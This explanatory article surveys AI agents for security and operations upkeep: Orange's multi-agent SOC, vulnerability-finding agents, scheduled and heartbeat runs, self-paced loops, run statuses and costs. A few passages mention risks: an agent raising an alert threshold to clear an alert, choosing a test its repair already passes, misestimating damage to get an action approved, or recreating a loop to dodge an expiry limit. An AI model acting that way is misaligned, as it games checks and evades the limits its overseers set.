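All these agents depend on a rule that someone has written to raise the alert. Willem Berroubache, a security architect at the telecom operator Orange, argues that writing such rules is the real bottleneck in an experienced SOC, because attacks change faster than people can write new rules. In InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, Berroubache describes a system that writes its own rules. It protects a 5G core, the central part of a mobile network that identifies phones and routes their traffic.

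An ordinary statistical program, an Isolation Forest, monitors the network continuously. It splits the data at random repeatedly and treats a reading as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. Only readings above a set threshold reach the language models. Berroubache's team at first sent too many events to the models, and discovered the cost and delays only under production load.

Five agents divide the work:

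| Agent | What starts it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | A reading above the anomaly threshold | A classification, and whether the pattern is new |
| Context | A request from another agent | Facts about the equipment, its customers and its recent history |
| Detection engineering | A task from the triage agent | A new detection rule with test data |
| Response | A task from the triage agent, at the same time | A proposed containment action |
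| Reviewer | A proposal from another agent | Approval, rejection or escalation to an analyst |

In Berroubache's sample message, the triage agent gives the detection agent 90 seconds to write a rule and allows a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5%. This is an "always watching" system under the four questions, because the statistical program runs continuously and the models work on bounded tasks.

The reviewer agent approves new rules, and people check a sample of them afterwards. The reviewer passes each proposal to a separate program instead of reasoning about safety in its prompt. The program applies a written policy and returns the same answer for the same input. In the published example, a new rule goes live automatically if it could disrupt no more than 0.5% of customer traffic, the proposing agent's confidence is at least 0.7, the change is reversible and the equipment is not on a list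 of sensitive elements. The limits for containment are stricter, at 0.2% of traffic and a confidence of 0.9.

The policy is predictable, but it relies on two unpredictable inputs, the proposing agent's estimates of the share of traffic at risk and of its own confidence. A model that badly underestimates the damage can therefore get a harmful action through. Berroubache writes that an action goes to an analyst if its estimated damage is above the limit, but the article's sample policy rejects it automatically. Automatically rejecting a containment action could leave a real threat in place without anyone hearing about it.

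The statistical filter can also miss attacks that look like normal traffic. The system reduces readings below the threshold to summary measurements and discards them, so no model examines them. Staff can tighten the threshold to control costs when the models are overloaded. But a large attack could cause that overload, and tightening the threshold would then send fewer readings to the models during the attack.

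Berroubache reports that the average time to detect an incident and the average time to respond each fell by about 40% compared with the same operator's earlier system on the same classes of incident. The data come from an internal benchmark and the operator's own incident records, and no outside group took part. The article gives neither the number of incidents nor the actual times, so the drop could be from ten minutes to six minutes or from ten hours to six hours.

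The claimed 12-fold reduction in human work covers only the time people spend on one new detection rule, which fell from about three hours to 15 minutes. The agents produced more than 80 rules, which took about 20 hours of human time if each took 15 minutes. But Berroubache says nobody would have written these rules before, so the agents added coverage rather than saving hours. The 15 minutes probably exclude the work of writing the reviewer's policy, which took several more rounds with the SOC team than Berroubache had planned for.

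It is also unclear how much of the system was in full use when the team measured it. In *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (June 2026), published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, Berroubache describes what appears to be the same system as still in development and being rolled out, with faster detection as a goal. The InfoQ article, however, calls it a current production pattern.

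### Agents that look for weaknesses

Other security agents look for flaws before an attacker does. One is AWS Security Agent, now part of the AWS Continuum product family. According to AWS, a customer can order a penetration test, an authorised attack on the customer's own application, by supplying its web address, login details, source code and documentation. The agent then tries to exploit suspected flaws to confirm that they are real. A customer can also order a scan of an entire code base or upload a design document for review. If the customer turns the feature on, the agent also reviews every pull request (a proposed code change awaiting approval) and posts its findings as comments.

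AWS describes these services as "continuously validating security from design to deployment", and writes in a blog post that such agents "run persistently without constant human oversight". But of the services listed, only the pull request review starts without someone asking for it, and it runs once per code change. The others run on demand, so a penetration test ordered on Monday does not cover new code released on Tuesday.

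AWS (2026) announced that since August 2026 customers have been able to cap a penetration test at a set number of task-hours, such as 20 or 30, after which the test stops. Task-hours add up across parallel tasks, so ten tasks running at once would use 30 task-hours in three hours. If a capped test finds nothing, the customer should check whether it finished, because it may have reached the cap before the agent tried everything it had planned.

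AWS comes closest to describing uninterrupted work in its promotion of Continuum. The company invites customers to keep Continuum running "between scheduled reviews" to work through the backlog, recheck earlier fixes and find new exposures. This description fits a persistent loop and a queue of bounded tasks equally well, and AWS doesn't specify what starts each piece of work.

The version of Continuum for code vulnerabilities went into limited preview in June 2026. According to AWS (2026), it collects findings from its own scans and the customer's other tools, ranks them, and tests in an isolated environment whether an attacker could exploit them. It then applies a quick, reversible protection and prepares a permanent fix, which goes through the customer's own review and release process. AWS says customers begin in a "learn mode" with a person involved and can later allow more automatic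 repairs for categories of flaw they choose. The customer's reviewers may not keep up with the fixes from an agent that can search a whole code base on request.

### More flaws found than fixed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps a public ledger that shows this problem. Its Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives partner companies a powerful model for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and reports flaws to their maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger of 2 November listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, citing counts from Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck.

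On its dashboard for the same date, Anthropic (2026) gives the numbers for each stage:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The dashboard lists 629 patches and the ledger only 217. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". Maintainers have therefore fixed about 12% of reported flaws by the dashboard's count and 4% by the ledger's.

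The choice of count matters even more for the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) contrasts nearly 12,000 new findings since early September with only 15 new fixes. But the dashboard's own count of patches rose by 208 in the same period, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) reports for September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so fixing had not stalled. Still, the number of flaws that the ledger lists as reported or fixed grew by almost 2,800, or more than 13 for every new patch. Some of that gap exists because patches take time and many of the reports were recent.

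The pace depends on people both at Anthropic and among the maintainers who receive its reports. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report. Of the 5,087 reported findings, 3,225 went to maintainers without a check by an outside firm, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. Since October, maintainers have also been able to request scans from Anthropic and sort the results themselves. This gets reports out faster but leaves maintainers to work out which ones are wrong.

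Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, Poireault writes. VulnCheck compares this with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are true positives, but the two figures measure different things. The 94.2% covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of all candidates. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it also counts duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer does not intend to fix, so a true positive can leave the maintainer with nothing to do.

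Severity ratings do little to help maintainers decide what to fix first when most findings are rated as urgent. Garrity found that, among the findings both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen points out, and has an interest in a dramatic story. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies find and fix in their own products. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, from May, reported that a release from one partner, Palo Alto Networks, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. A company that searches its own code can also assign its own staff to fix it, which Anthropic can't do for an open-source project.

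Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search of open-source code and reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, across 15 projects. Cornelißen credits the checks on each finding before a maintainer sees it. Both programmes sent each project an average of seven or eight reports, so the smaller total doesn't obviously explain the difference in fix rates. But the maintainers Cornelißen contacted may have had longer to respond, or their projects may have been easier to fix, so the comparison supports checking findings first but doesn't prove that this caused the difference.

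## Scheduled upkeep and the designs closest to a persistent loop

Much of the work of keeping systems healthy starts without an alert. No alert goes off when a storage account loses its encryption setting, a cloud bill creeps up, or a certificate is a month from expiring, unless someone has written a rule for it. Makers of agents handle this upkeep with scheduled runs. When the runs are frequent enough and each one carries over information from the last, the result starts to resemble a persistent loop.

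### Upkeep on a clock

In Azure SRE Agent, a scheduled task is a plain-language instruction that runs at a set frequency. *Proactive Monitoring Made Simple with Azure SRE Agent* (dchelupati, 2025) suggests a daily check that storage accounts are encrypted, a weekly cost comparison that flags any service up more than 20%, and a health summary of virtual machines every four hours. A team can also schedule dependency updates, which replace outdated versions of the libraries a program relies on. Once a week, an agent looks for new versions, tests one and opens a pull request.

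At the set time, the agent plans its approach, queries the monitoring tools and writes a summary, according to Microsoft's *Scheduled tasks*. The customer can set an end date or a maximum number of runs. If three runs in a row fail, the task's status changes to "Failed", according to Microsoft's *Create a scheduled task*. A daily check can therefore fail for three days before the task list shows it, although each run's record contains the error.

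By default, the agent may act without approval during these tasks, and every run continues the same conversation. Customers can also choose a model for each task. Microsoft's *Scheduled Tasks*, a page on the product's site, recommends the cheapest tier for simple polling and lists "reduced accuracy" as its drawback. A team that checks more often to catch more faults may end up using a less accurate model for each check.

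AWS DevOps Agent's weekly evaluation reviews past investigations rather than live systems. According to AWS's *Proactive incident prevention*, the agent looks for improvements in monitoring, infrastructure, release procedures or code that would have prevented whole classes of recent incidents. Customers can pause the schedule, start an evaluation immediately or stop one in progress. For a code change, the agent can write a specification that an engineer passes to a coding agent.

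The evaluation is based on investigations, so it has no evidence about a certificate that is about to expire for the first time. Its clean-up rule can also remove advice about rare failures. A recommendation may disappear after about six weeks if nobody has marked it as kept or implemented and it would have prevented no new incident. Advice to automate the renewal of a yearly certificate could therefore disappear more than ten months before the next expiry, so a team should click "Keep" on anything that guards against a rare fault.

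Customers can build custom agents to check live systems, a feature AWS (2026) announced in June. One example reviews the past 24 hours of logs for anomalies. Runs can be scheduled at an interval or by a calendar rule, and since September a message from a connected tool can also start one, according to AWS. AWS's *Executing custom agents* explains that a custom agent can have only one run at a time, so a 30-minute interval is too short for a check that takes 40 minutes. AWS's *Managing custom agents* lists a one-hour limit for each run, after which the run's status becomes "Timed out".

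### A daily certificate check

To keep its certificates valid, the online shop's team could schedule this task for eight every morning:

> Connect to each address in the shop's address list and read the expiry date of the certificate the server presents. Post one table with the address, the expiry date, the days left and the responsible team. Put certificates with 30 days or less at the top, and mark those with 7 days or less as urgent. List every address you could not check, with the reason. State how many addresses are on the list and how many you checked. Do not renew or change anything. Stop once you have posted the table.

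The warning threshold for expiring certificates has to exceed the interval between checks by enough time to renew. If checks are *T* days apart and the threshold is *D* days, the first warning arrives between *D* − *T* and *D* days before expiry. A daily check with a 30-day threshold leaves at least 29 days to renew. With a weekly check and a 7-day threshold, the first warning could come on the last day. In AWS's examples for a "certificate-checker" agent, a user asks it to report certificates expiring within 30 days or to focus on the next seven.

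A 30-day threshold also gives the agent about 30 chances to report each certificate, so one failed run does little harm. But every run will miss an address that isn't on the list, so someone has to compare the list with the company's real addresses now and then, or schedule a separate monthly run to do it.

The task specifies the certificate that the server presents because a renewed certificate can sit in storage while the server keeps using the old one. It includes the two counts because "nothing is expiring" could also mean that the agent reached none of the servers. A successful run status does not rule that out. Anthropic marks a scheduled run of its coding agent, Claude Code, as succeeded if the session ended without reporting a failure, and blocked network requests appear only in the transcript.

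Each run ends when the agent posts the table. The model may not follow the instruction to stop, so the team also needs a limit that software enforces, such as AWS's one-hour limit. The scheduled checks should continue for as long as the shop has a website. If they had an end date, the team might not notice that they had stopped until a certificate expired.

A short script is enough to compare dates with a limit. The agent is more useful for the work around the comparison, such as finding out which team owns a forgotten address. The agent could also run the script and interpret the result.

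### Faults that fall between checks

Suppose a release at 10:00 a.m. puts an expired certificate on the checkout server, and an engineer reverses it at 10:30. Customers see security warnings for 30 minutes, but the daily 8:00 a.m. check finds nothing wrong that day or the next. If such faults start at random times, the chance that a check catches one is the fault's duration divided by the time between checks. A daily check has one chance in 48 of catching a 30-minute fault, and an hourly check has one in two.

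These odds apply to checks that look only at the present state. A check that reads records can find a fault that has already cleared, which is why Microsoft's example health check looks for restarts in the last 24 hours. But it finds the fault late, and only if the fault left a record. For example, a customer who left after seeing a browser warning may not appear in the shop's logs.

Successive runs can also leave gaps in coverage. If a daily run fails, the next one reads only its own 24 hours, so the previous day goes unread. Claude Code's local scheduler does not make up for runs it missed while the agent was busy, according to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*. Telling the agent to read everything since the last successful run is safer, if it can look up when that was. An ordinary monitoring rule that tries each address every minute is better for catching a fault as short as the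 half-hour certificate error.

### Agents with a heartbeat

Checking more often narrows these gaps, and some agents run every few minutes, day and night. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and reach through chat apps, has a heartbeat feature. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, it runs the model every 30 minutes by default (48 times a day), or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login.

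Each heartbeat is normally a new turn in the agent's main conversation, so the model starts with what it and the user have already written there. The standard prompt tells it to read a checklist file, follow it strictly and not repeat old tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed all-clear code, which OpenClaw discards. The run ends when the model replies or, by default, after ten minutes. OpenClaw skips the run if the checklist file is empty. If there is no checklist file, the run goes ahead and the model chooses what to do.

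Heartbeats continue until the user sets the interval to zero. They do not count as activity that keeps the conversation alive, so the conversation can expire, but the checklist stays. Users can give the agent standing permission to rewrite the checklist when it is out of date. The agent's 2:00 run can then change what its 2:30 run checks, which is about as close as any of these designs comes to a self-directed loop.

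Anyone who uses heartbeats for operations work should test that warnings arrive. By default, OpenClaw runs the heartbeat but doesn't send the result to any outside channel. It also discards a reply that begins or ends with the all-clear code if the remaining text is 300 characters or fewer. If the model wrote "search certificate expires tomorrow" and added the code, nobody would see the warning.

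Lens, which makes software for managing Kubernetes, has built a similar feature for operations. Lens' *Heartbeat Monitoring* calls it "always-on", but it runs on a timer. Each time the timer goes off, the agent loads its instructions, checks the systems and writes a report. Lens drops the report if it is empty or exactly repeats one delivered in the last 24 hours. Otherwise, a fast language model compares it with the last alert to determine whether to deliver it. This saves people from reading the same warning every half hour, but the model could treat a gradually worsening fault as a repeat each time.

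### Agents that choose their next run

A person sets the interval between heartbeats, but in Claude Code the model can set the interval itself. According to Anthropic, if a user types "/loop" with a task but no interval, the model works on the task and then picks a delay of between one minute and one hour before the next run. It picks a short delay when a software build is about to finish and a longer one when nothing is pending, and it prints the reason.

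The model can also end the loop when it considers the task complete. If it neither schedules another run nor ends the loop, Claude Code runs it once more after about 20 minutes. If it again schedules nothing, Claude Code ends the loop. The user can cancel at any time, and every recurring task expires after seven days so that a forgotten loop cannot run indefinitely.

When a user types "/loop" without a task, the model follows a built-in maintenance instruction to continue unfinished work, look after the current pull request and, when nothing else is pending, look for bugs or simplify code. This work may never finish, because there is nearly always another bug to look for. Anthropic forbids the model from starting anything outside that scope, but the seven-day expiry is the firmer limit.

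Users may be able to avoid even the expiry. Anthropic advises those who need more than a week to cancel the task and create it again, and the model has tools to do both. A user could probably instruct it to do so on the sixth day of every week, so that the series has no fixed end. Lens also gives its agent tools to create and delete scheduled tasks, according to its *Scheduled Operations*, although the tasks run in a restricted mode.

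### Agents inside Kubernetes

HolmesGPT, an open-source investigation agent, can be installed inside the group of machines it checks. According to HolmesGPT's *Holmes Operator* page, it "runs in the background 24/7" and uses one-time and scheduled health checks to find problems before customers notice them.

HolmesGPT's *Scheduled Health Checks* describes an ordinary program that stays running and creates a separate check at each scheduled time, similar to Kubernetes' own controllers and Jobs. In each check, the model answers a question such as whether all the programs in one part of the system are healthy. The time limit is 30 seconds by default and five minutes at most, and the result is "pass", "fail" or "error". The separate "error" result keeps a check that could not run from being mistaken for a pass.

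A check that runs every five minutes makes at least 288 model calls a day, and HolmesGPT recommends starting with hourly or daily checks. The default mode stores results without sending alerts, so a customer who overlooks the setting might not learn that a check has been failing all night. The schedule's history also keeps only ten results by default, which covers less than an hour at five-minute intervals.

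The software company STCLab instead has HolmesGPT make a first diagnosis of each alert, using a pipeline described in *Auto-Diagnosing Kubernetes Alerts* (Millie, 2026).

Mezmo, which sells software for handling monitoring data, demonstrates a faster schedule with its AURA agent. In *Scheduled Autonomous AI SRE Agent as a Kubernetes Guardian*, a new process starts every two minutes, checks one program, changes the number of running copies if something is wrong, records the result and exits. Runs cannot overlap, and the agent's tools let it change only the number of copies. Mezmo chose to start a new process each time, though it could have sent each request to a service that was already running.

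Each run starts a new process with no memory of what the last one did. If the shop's checkout fails because of a bad release, adding copies will not help, but the next run may add more two minutes later. That run could find signs of the earlier change in the events Kubernetes records, but only if it checked them.

### Coding agents used for upkeep

Other upkeep consists of small changes to code. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, announced a feature for building "always-on agents that run based on triggers and instructions you define" (Cursor's *Automations*). The triggers include a scheduled time, a new pull request, a failed test and a PagerDuty incident. Each automation keeps notes between runs by default, and Cursor warns that untrusted input could lead to misleading notes that affect later runs.

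Some of these automations have no clear end because, according to Cursor, they can continue in later runs on the same agent. The work may therefore not be finished when a run is marked as finished, and the API does not mark the last run. Cursor advises users to keep checking for ten minutes after a run ends, though another may start even after that.

Anthropic's cloud version of scheduled tasks, formerly called routines, has clearer limits. Runs can start on a schedule, at most once an hour, or in response to a GitHub event or a request from other software. Each run normally gets a new session, but within a project it can continue an existing conversation. If the connection to GitHub breaks, the task skips its runs and turns itself off after 72 hours.

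GitHub's Agentic Workflows can run as often as every five minutes, according to GitHub's *Triggers*. Before the model starts, ordinary software can search the repository and skip the run if it finds a match. A team could use this to skip a dependency update while the previous one still awaits review, so the agent doesn't produce changes faster than people can read them.

A workflow can also have a deadline after which no new runs start. *Triggers* states that recompiling the workflow (regenerating the file that GitHub executes) resets the deadline. GitHub's more recent *Ephemerals* says this happens only if the user adds a particular option. A team that relies on the deadline should check the stored date after recompiling.

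GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) profiles jsweep, an agent that cleans up a folder of neglected scripts "one file at a time, forever". Although the goal is open-ended, jsweep cleans exactly one file a day, so each day's work is limited and a person can review the change before the next one arrives.

### From a single run to a loop

The table lists these designs in order, with those closest to a persistent loop at the bottom. Settings are the defaults unless otherwise noted.

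| Design | What wakes the model | What ends a run | What carries over | What ends the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS or Azure investigation | An alert or a person | A diagnosis, a limit or a person | Stored notes | Each incident is separate |
| HolmesGPT check | A schedule, such as every five minutes | An answer, or 30 seconds | Nothing the model must read | A person disables it |
| Claude Code cloud task | A schedule (hourly at most), a request or a GitHub event | The session ends | Usually nothing | A person, or 72 hours without GitHub |
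| AWS custom agent | A schedule, an event or a person | A result, an error, a person or one hour | Memory stores, if attached | A person pauses or deletes it |
| Cursor automation | A schedule or an event | The agent finishes, but may resume | Notes | A person turns it off |
| Azure scheduled task | A schedule | A summary or an error | The whole conversation | A person, or an optional date or run limit |
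| OpenClaw heartbeat | A timer, every 30 minutes | A reply, or ten minutes | The conversation and a checklist | A person sets the interval to zero |
| Claude Code self-paced loop | A time the model chose | The turn ends | The conversation | The model, a person or seven days |

In every design, runs end and the model pauses between them. But the runs in OpenClaw's heartbeat and Claude Code's self-paced loop depend on each other, which weakens the claim that deployed agents are just bounded runs. Both come from general-purpose or coding tools, though Lens shows that the heartbeat is also used in operations work.

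Frequent wake-ups effectively become a loop when each run starts from the last one's conclusions before a person has checked them. Suppose that at 2:00 a heartbeat agent detects a growing queue of unpaid orders at a shop and wrongly records it as the normal overnight backlog. At 2:30 it reads that explanation and reuses it. By 7:00 it may have repeated the mistake ten times, and the engineer who wakes up finds a conversation in which all the runs appear to agree.

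Frequent runs alone do not create a persistent loop. HolmesGPT can run six times as often as OpenClaw's heartbeat, but each check assesses the queue afresh. An Azure scheduled task that runs once a day in a shared conversation gives people time to correct it between runs. If the same task ran every two minutes, it would be a loop in practice, even though Microsoft's software starts and ends every run. OpenClaw users can stop context from carrying over by giving each heartbeat a new session, and Azure customers can do the same by choosing a new conversation for each run.

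### The case for persistence and the case for runs

A model that never stopped could, in principle, notice slow drift that no single reading reveals. A fresh run can too, because the monitoring system keeps old readings and the agent can ask for six weeks of them. Microsoft argues that its scheduled tasks can catch such drift, and gives the examples of error rates that rise 15% from one day to the next without reaching the alert limit, and storage that will be full in three days at its current growth. It offers no measurements of how often the agent catches these trends.

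The comparison the task makes matters more. One of Microsoft's sample instructions compares today's spending with the average of the past seven days and flags a rise of more than 20%. If the bill grew by 2% every day, it would double in 35 days, but the task would never flag it because each day's spending would be only about 8% above that average. The weekly comparison that dchelupati suggests would also miss the increase, which would be about 15% a week. A model that ran continuously and compared each day with the last few would do no better. Comparing spending with a fixed baseline, such as the same month last year or an agreed budget, would reveal the growth.

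The case for a persistent loop is stronger for faults that no rule anticipates, like the one at Zenchef. But an open-ended scheduled run, such as AWS's daily search of the logs for anomalies, can also look for such faults, up to a day later. Agents work mostly from recorded logs and measurements, so a model that read them continuously would mainly find the same evidence earlier. It would have a real advantage only for faults that were brief, unforeseen and visible in the system's live state but not in its records.

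Continuity also helps when a problem takes several attempts, as the Mezmo demonstration suggests. An agent can try something else if it has a record that the last change did not work. A short note about what it tried would often be enough, without the rest of the conversation.

However, running a model more often costs more, and much of the work finds nothing. In *3 Ways to Get More from Azure SRE Agent*, dchelupati (2026) calculates that a task scheduled every two minutes runs 720 times a day, and recommends a thorough hourly check instead, or a signal from the source system when something changes. More frequent checks also produce more errors. A model that raises a false alarm once in 200 checks would do so about twice a year if it ran daily, but three or four times a day if it ran every two minutes.

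As dchelupati points out, an hourly task adds 24 exchanges a day to a shared conversation, and after a week the model reads well over a hundred of them before it starts work. dchelupati's concern is the cost, but old mistakes in the conversation can also mislead the model.

Separate runs are also easier to audit than one long conversation. AWS records every tool call, result and message in a custom agent's run, along with what started the run and how it ended. An engineer can compare Tuesday's certificate check with Monday's and see where they differ. In a conversation that has gone on for weeks, the cause of a bad judgement may be hundreds of turns back.

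For most upkeep, bounded runs with access to old data and a few notes provide most of the benefits of a persistent agent, and they leave constant monitoring to software that does it better. After the agent investigates a new kind of fault, AWS's weekly evaluation can recommend an alert for it. Once an engineer adds the alert rule, the next occurrence triggers an investigation without waiting for a scheduled check.

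## Ending a run, paying for it and keeping memory

An operations agent's run can end before the agent finds what it is looking for. It may hit a time limit or use up the month's budget while checkout is still failing. How the run ends also affects what the agent has in memory when the same alert next fires.

### How a run can end

An investigation can end with a cause, a verified fix or inconclusive evidence. A person can also cancel it, or it can run out of time or money. AWS DevOps Agent reports these outcomes to EventBridge but does not have a separate label for each. AWS lists five statuses for an investigation that is no longer waiting or in progress: completed, failed, timed out, cancelled and, for an alert merged into another investigation, linked.

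| What happened | Status in AWS's events | What the team still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found a likely cause | Completed | Check the cause and make the repair |
| The evidence was inconclusive | None of its own; probably completed | Read the summary and continue from there |
| The agent verified a fix | None of its own | Confirm that customers can use the service |
| A person stopped the run | Cancelled | Make sure that someone took over |
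| The run reached its time limit | Timed out | Take over, or restart with a narrower question |
| The budget ran out | None of its own; probably cancelled | Raise the limit or take over |
| An error stopped the run | Failed | Look for a broken connection or missing access |

"Completed" is the status most likely to mislead. A dashboard that counts completed investigations as successes probably includes those in which the agent looked everywhere and found nothing. Someone has to read the written summary to tell them apart. If the agent wrote a summary, the event includes its identifier, but AWS clarified in September 2026 that no operation fetches a record by its identifier, so the team's software has to list the investigation's records.

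Mitigation has its own events, which are easy to misread. In AWS's examples, an investigation finishes at 18:10 and its mitigation at 18:20. Both events have the same task number, the status "COMPLETED" and the task type "INVESTIGATION", so software has to use the event's name to determine which stage has finished. When AWS documented these events in March 2026, the agent could write a mitigation plan but not carry it out. "Mitigation Completed" therefore meant only that the plan was ready, and the shop's checkout could still be down.

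Since November 2026, a second agent, the Fast agent, has worked alongside the main investigation and shown a preliminary root cause before the run ends. An engineer who acts on that cause should keep the main investigation open, because it may reach a different conclusion.

### How long runs last

AWS's *Quotas* lists no maximum length for investigations, although they can time out. Vendors' examples suggest that most last well under an hour. In a timeline from Microsoft, Azure SRE Agent investigates for two to ten minutes and a person approves the repair 10 to 15 minutes after the alert, so waiting for approval may take as long as the investigation. AWS reports that Western Governors University used the AWS agent to resolve one disruption in 28 minutes, compared with an estimated two hours without it. This is a single success chosen for a product page, and the two-hour figure is a guess.

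A broader study also found that agents work unsupervised for only short stretches. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and carried out 20 case studies across many industries. It found that 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene. Those steps could be quick log searches or slow software tests, so the figure doesn't convert into minutes.

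In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A turn ends when the model finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, so a short turn may just mean a small task. Coding also usually has a person at the keyboard, while an operations agent may start work when everyone is asleep.

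Run length matters more when several incidents happen at once, because AWS allows only three investigations at a time in each agent space. If each takes 20 minutes, the agent can finish nine an hour. If a network failure raised 12 alerts that the agent treated as separate, the last three investigations would start an hour late, assuming AWS queues the extra ones, as its "pending start" status suggests. Customers can ask for a higher limit, but AWS may take hours or days to grant it, so they need to ask before an outage.

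An agent space can run at most ten chats, five custom agents and one prevention evaluation at a time. Long runs can fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. AWS says that since July, a custom agent nearing this limit has handed the work to a subagent with the same tools.

### Why a cleared alert proves little

The simplest test of a repair is whether the alert has cleared, which Google's AI Operator checks after a waiting period. But an alert measures a symptom, which can disappear while the fault remains.

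In the shop's outage, the faulty release went out at 1:40 and the alert for database connections fired at 2:03. Suppose the agent restarts the program at 2:30, which frees all the connections the release had failed to return. Checkout works again, the alert clears and a check at 2:40 finds nothing wrong. But the program is still using up connections, and at the same rate the alert would fire again at about 2:53. A waiting period has to be longer than the time the fault takes to produce its symptom, which is 23 minutes here and could be days for a slow memory leak.

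Alerts can also clear because things got worse. A rule that counts failed checkouts will count none if the shop's front page breaks, since no customer can reach the checkout. An agent with permission to edit alert rules could also clear the alert by raising the rule's threshold.

A better test checks what customers need and what the diagnosis predicts. For the shop, the agent could place a test order and compare the checkout success rate with the usual rate for that hour, so that low traffic at night doesn't look like a recovery. If the release is the cause, the number of open connections should stop climbing after a rollback. If it keeps climbing, the diagnosis is wrong or incomplete, even if every order is going through. The team should write these checks before the run starts, because an agent that picks its own test afterwards may choose one that its repair has already passed.

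AWS has recently added a check of this kind. Its agent can carry out a mitigation plan in stages once an operator approves, and AWS says it "confirms afterward that the issue is resolved". AWS doesn't specify what evidence counts as confirmation or how long the agent waits. A team can test this by introducing a fault that a restart hides for half an hour and seeing whether the agent reports it as resolved.

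### What one investigation costs

Microsoft charges for Azure SRE Agent in Azure Agent Units. According to Microsoft's *Pricing and Billing*, an agent uses four units an hour for as long as it exists, or 2,920 in a 730-hour month. At the $0.10 a unit in Microsoft's cost example, the month costs $292, though prices can differ by region.

Work costs extra. Microsoft counts tokens, the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes, and charges different rates for four types. Repeated text is cheaper because the system can read it from a cache, a temporary store of text that the model has already processed. For a typical incident investigation with the model Claude Opus 4.6, Microsoft's estimates work out as follows:

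| Token type | Tokens | Units per million | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 200,000 | 100 | 20.00 |
| Output | 15,000 | 500 | 7.50 |
| Read from the cache | 150,000 | 10 | 1.50 |
| Written to the cache | 50,000 | 125 | 6.25 |
| Total | | | 35.25 |

The investigation costs about 35.3 units, or $3.53. Almost four fifths of that is for text the model reads and the rest is for its output, so a narrower log search saves more than a shorter report. By the same method, a quick question such as "Show me recent alerts" costs about 3.8 units and a full remediation costs 86.5.

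Microsoft says these rates took effect on 15 April 2026, and it listed the same rates in May and November. The main change is a 30-day waiver of the fixed charge for eligible new customers, who still pay the charge for work.

With GPT 5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model, the same investigation would cost 11.7 units. Microsoft argues that Opus often needs fewer tool calls, which can offset its higher rates. But to match that cost in this example, Opus would have to use only a third as many tokens. Any real advantage would be better diagnoses, which a team can test on its own past incidents.

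### What constant checking would cost

The price of a quick question also gives a rough idea of the cost of monitoring with a language model. The checking rates below are illustrative, not recommendations or records of actual use. Each check costs 3.775 units, the unrounded price of Microsoft's quick question.

| Frequency | Checks a month | Units a month | Cost at $0.10 a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
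| Every minute | 43,800 | About 165,000 | $16,500 |
| Every hour | 730 | About 2,760 | $276 |
| Every day | 30 | About 113 | $11 |

A check every minute would cost almost 57 times the fixed charge, and would only look for recent alerts, which Azure SRE Agent's scanner already does every 60 seconds. An hourly check would roughly double the cost of an otherwise idle agent. The checks would cost about a third as much with GPT 5.3 Codex, and more with either model if they shared a growing conversation.

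AWS has no fixed charge. According to AWS re:Post's *How do I monitor and control AWS DevOps Agent costs?*, customers pay $0.0083 for each second the agent works, or about $30 an hour. An eight-minute investigation costs $3.98, and 80 of them cost $319 a month. On Azure, 80 investigations of the size Microsoft describes would cost $282, plus the fixed $292. The comparison is rough because the two agents did not handle the same incidents. AWS also bills separately for the log queries its agent runs, and customers with paid support plans get credits that can cover part or all of the cost.

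### When a spending cap stops the agent

Azure customers can set a monthly cap of 500 to 1,000,000 on the units their agent uses for work. When the agent reaches the cap, it stops answering questions and taking action until the next month or until someone raises the cap, but the fixed charge continues.

The lowest cap covers only 14 investigations, or five full remediations, so it is less prudent for a small team than it looks. The night of the shop's two faults would use up five of the 14 investigations. After two such nights, only four would be left. On a third, the agent would become unavailable in the middle of the incident, and the team would still pay $292 for the month to keep it provisioned.

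Routine work counts toward the same cap. An hourly check that costs as much as a quick question would use up 500 units in five and a half days, even with no incidents. A check mistakenly set to run every minute would use them up in just over two hours. A team could put scheduled work on a separate agent with its own cap, but it would then pay the fixed charge twice.

A cap protects against runaway tasks, so teams should keep it but set it higher. Fifty extra investigations would cost about 1,760 units, or $176, which is less than a month's fixed charge. The cap should cover the worst week the team can remember, with room for repairs. Someone on call also needs permission to raise the cap, and any increase takes effect immediately.

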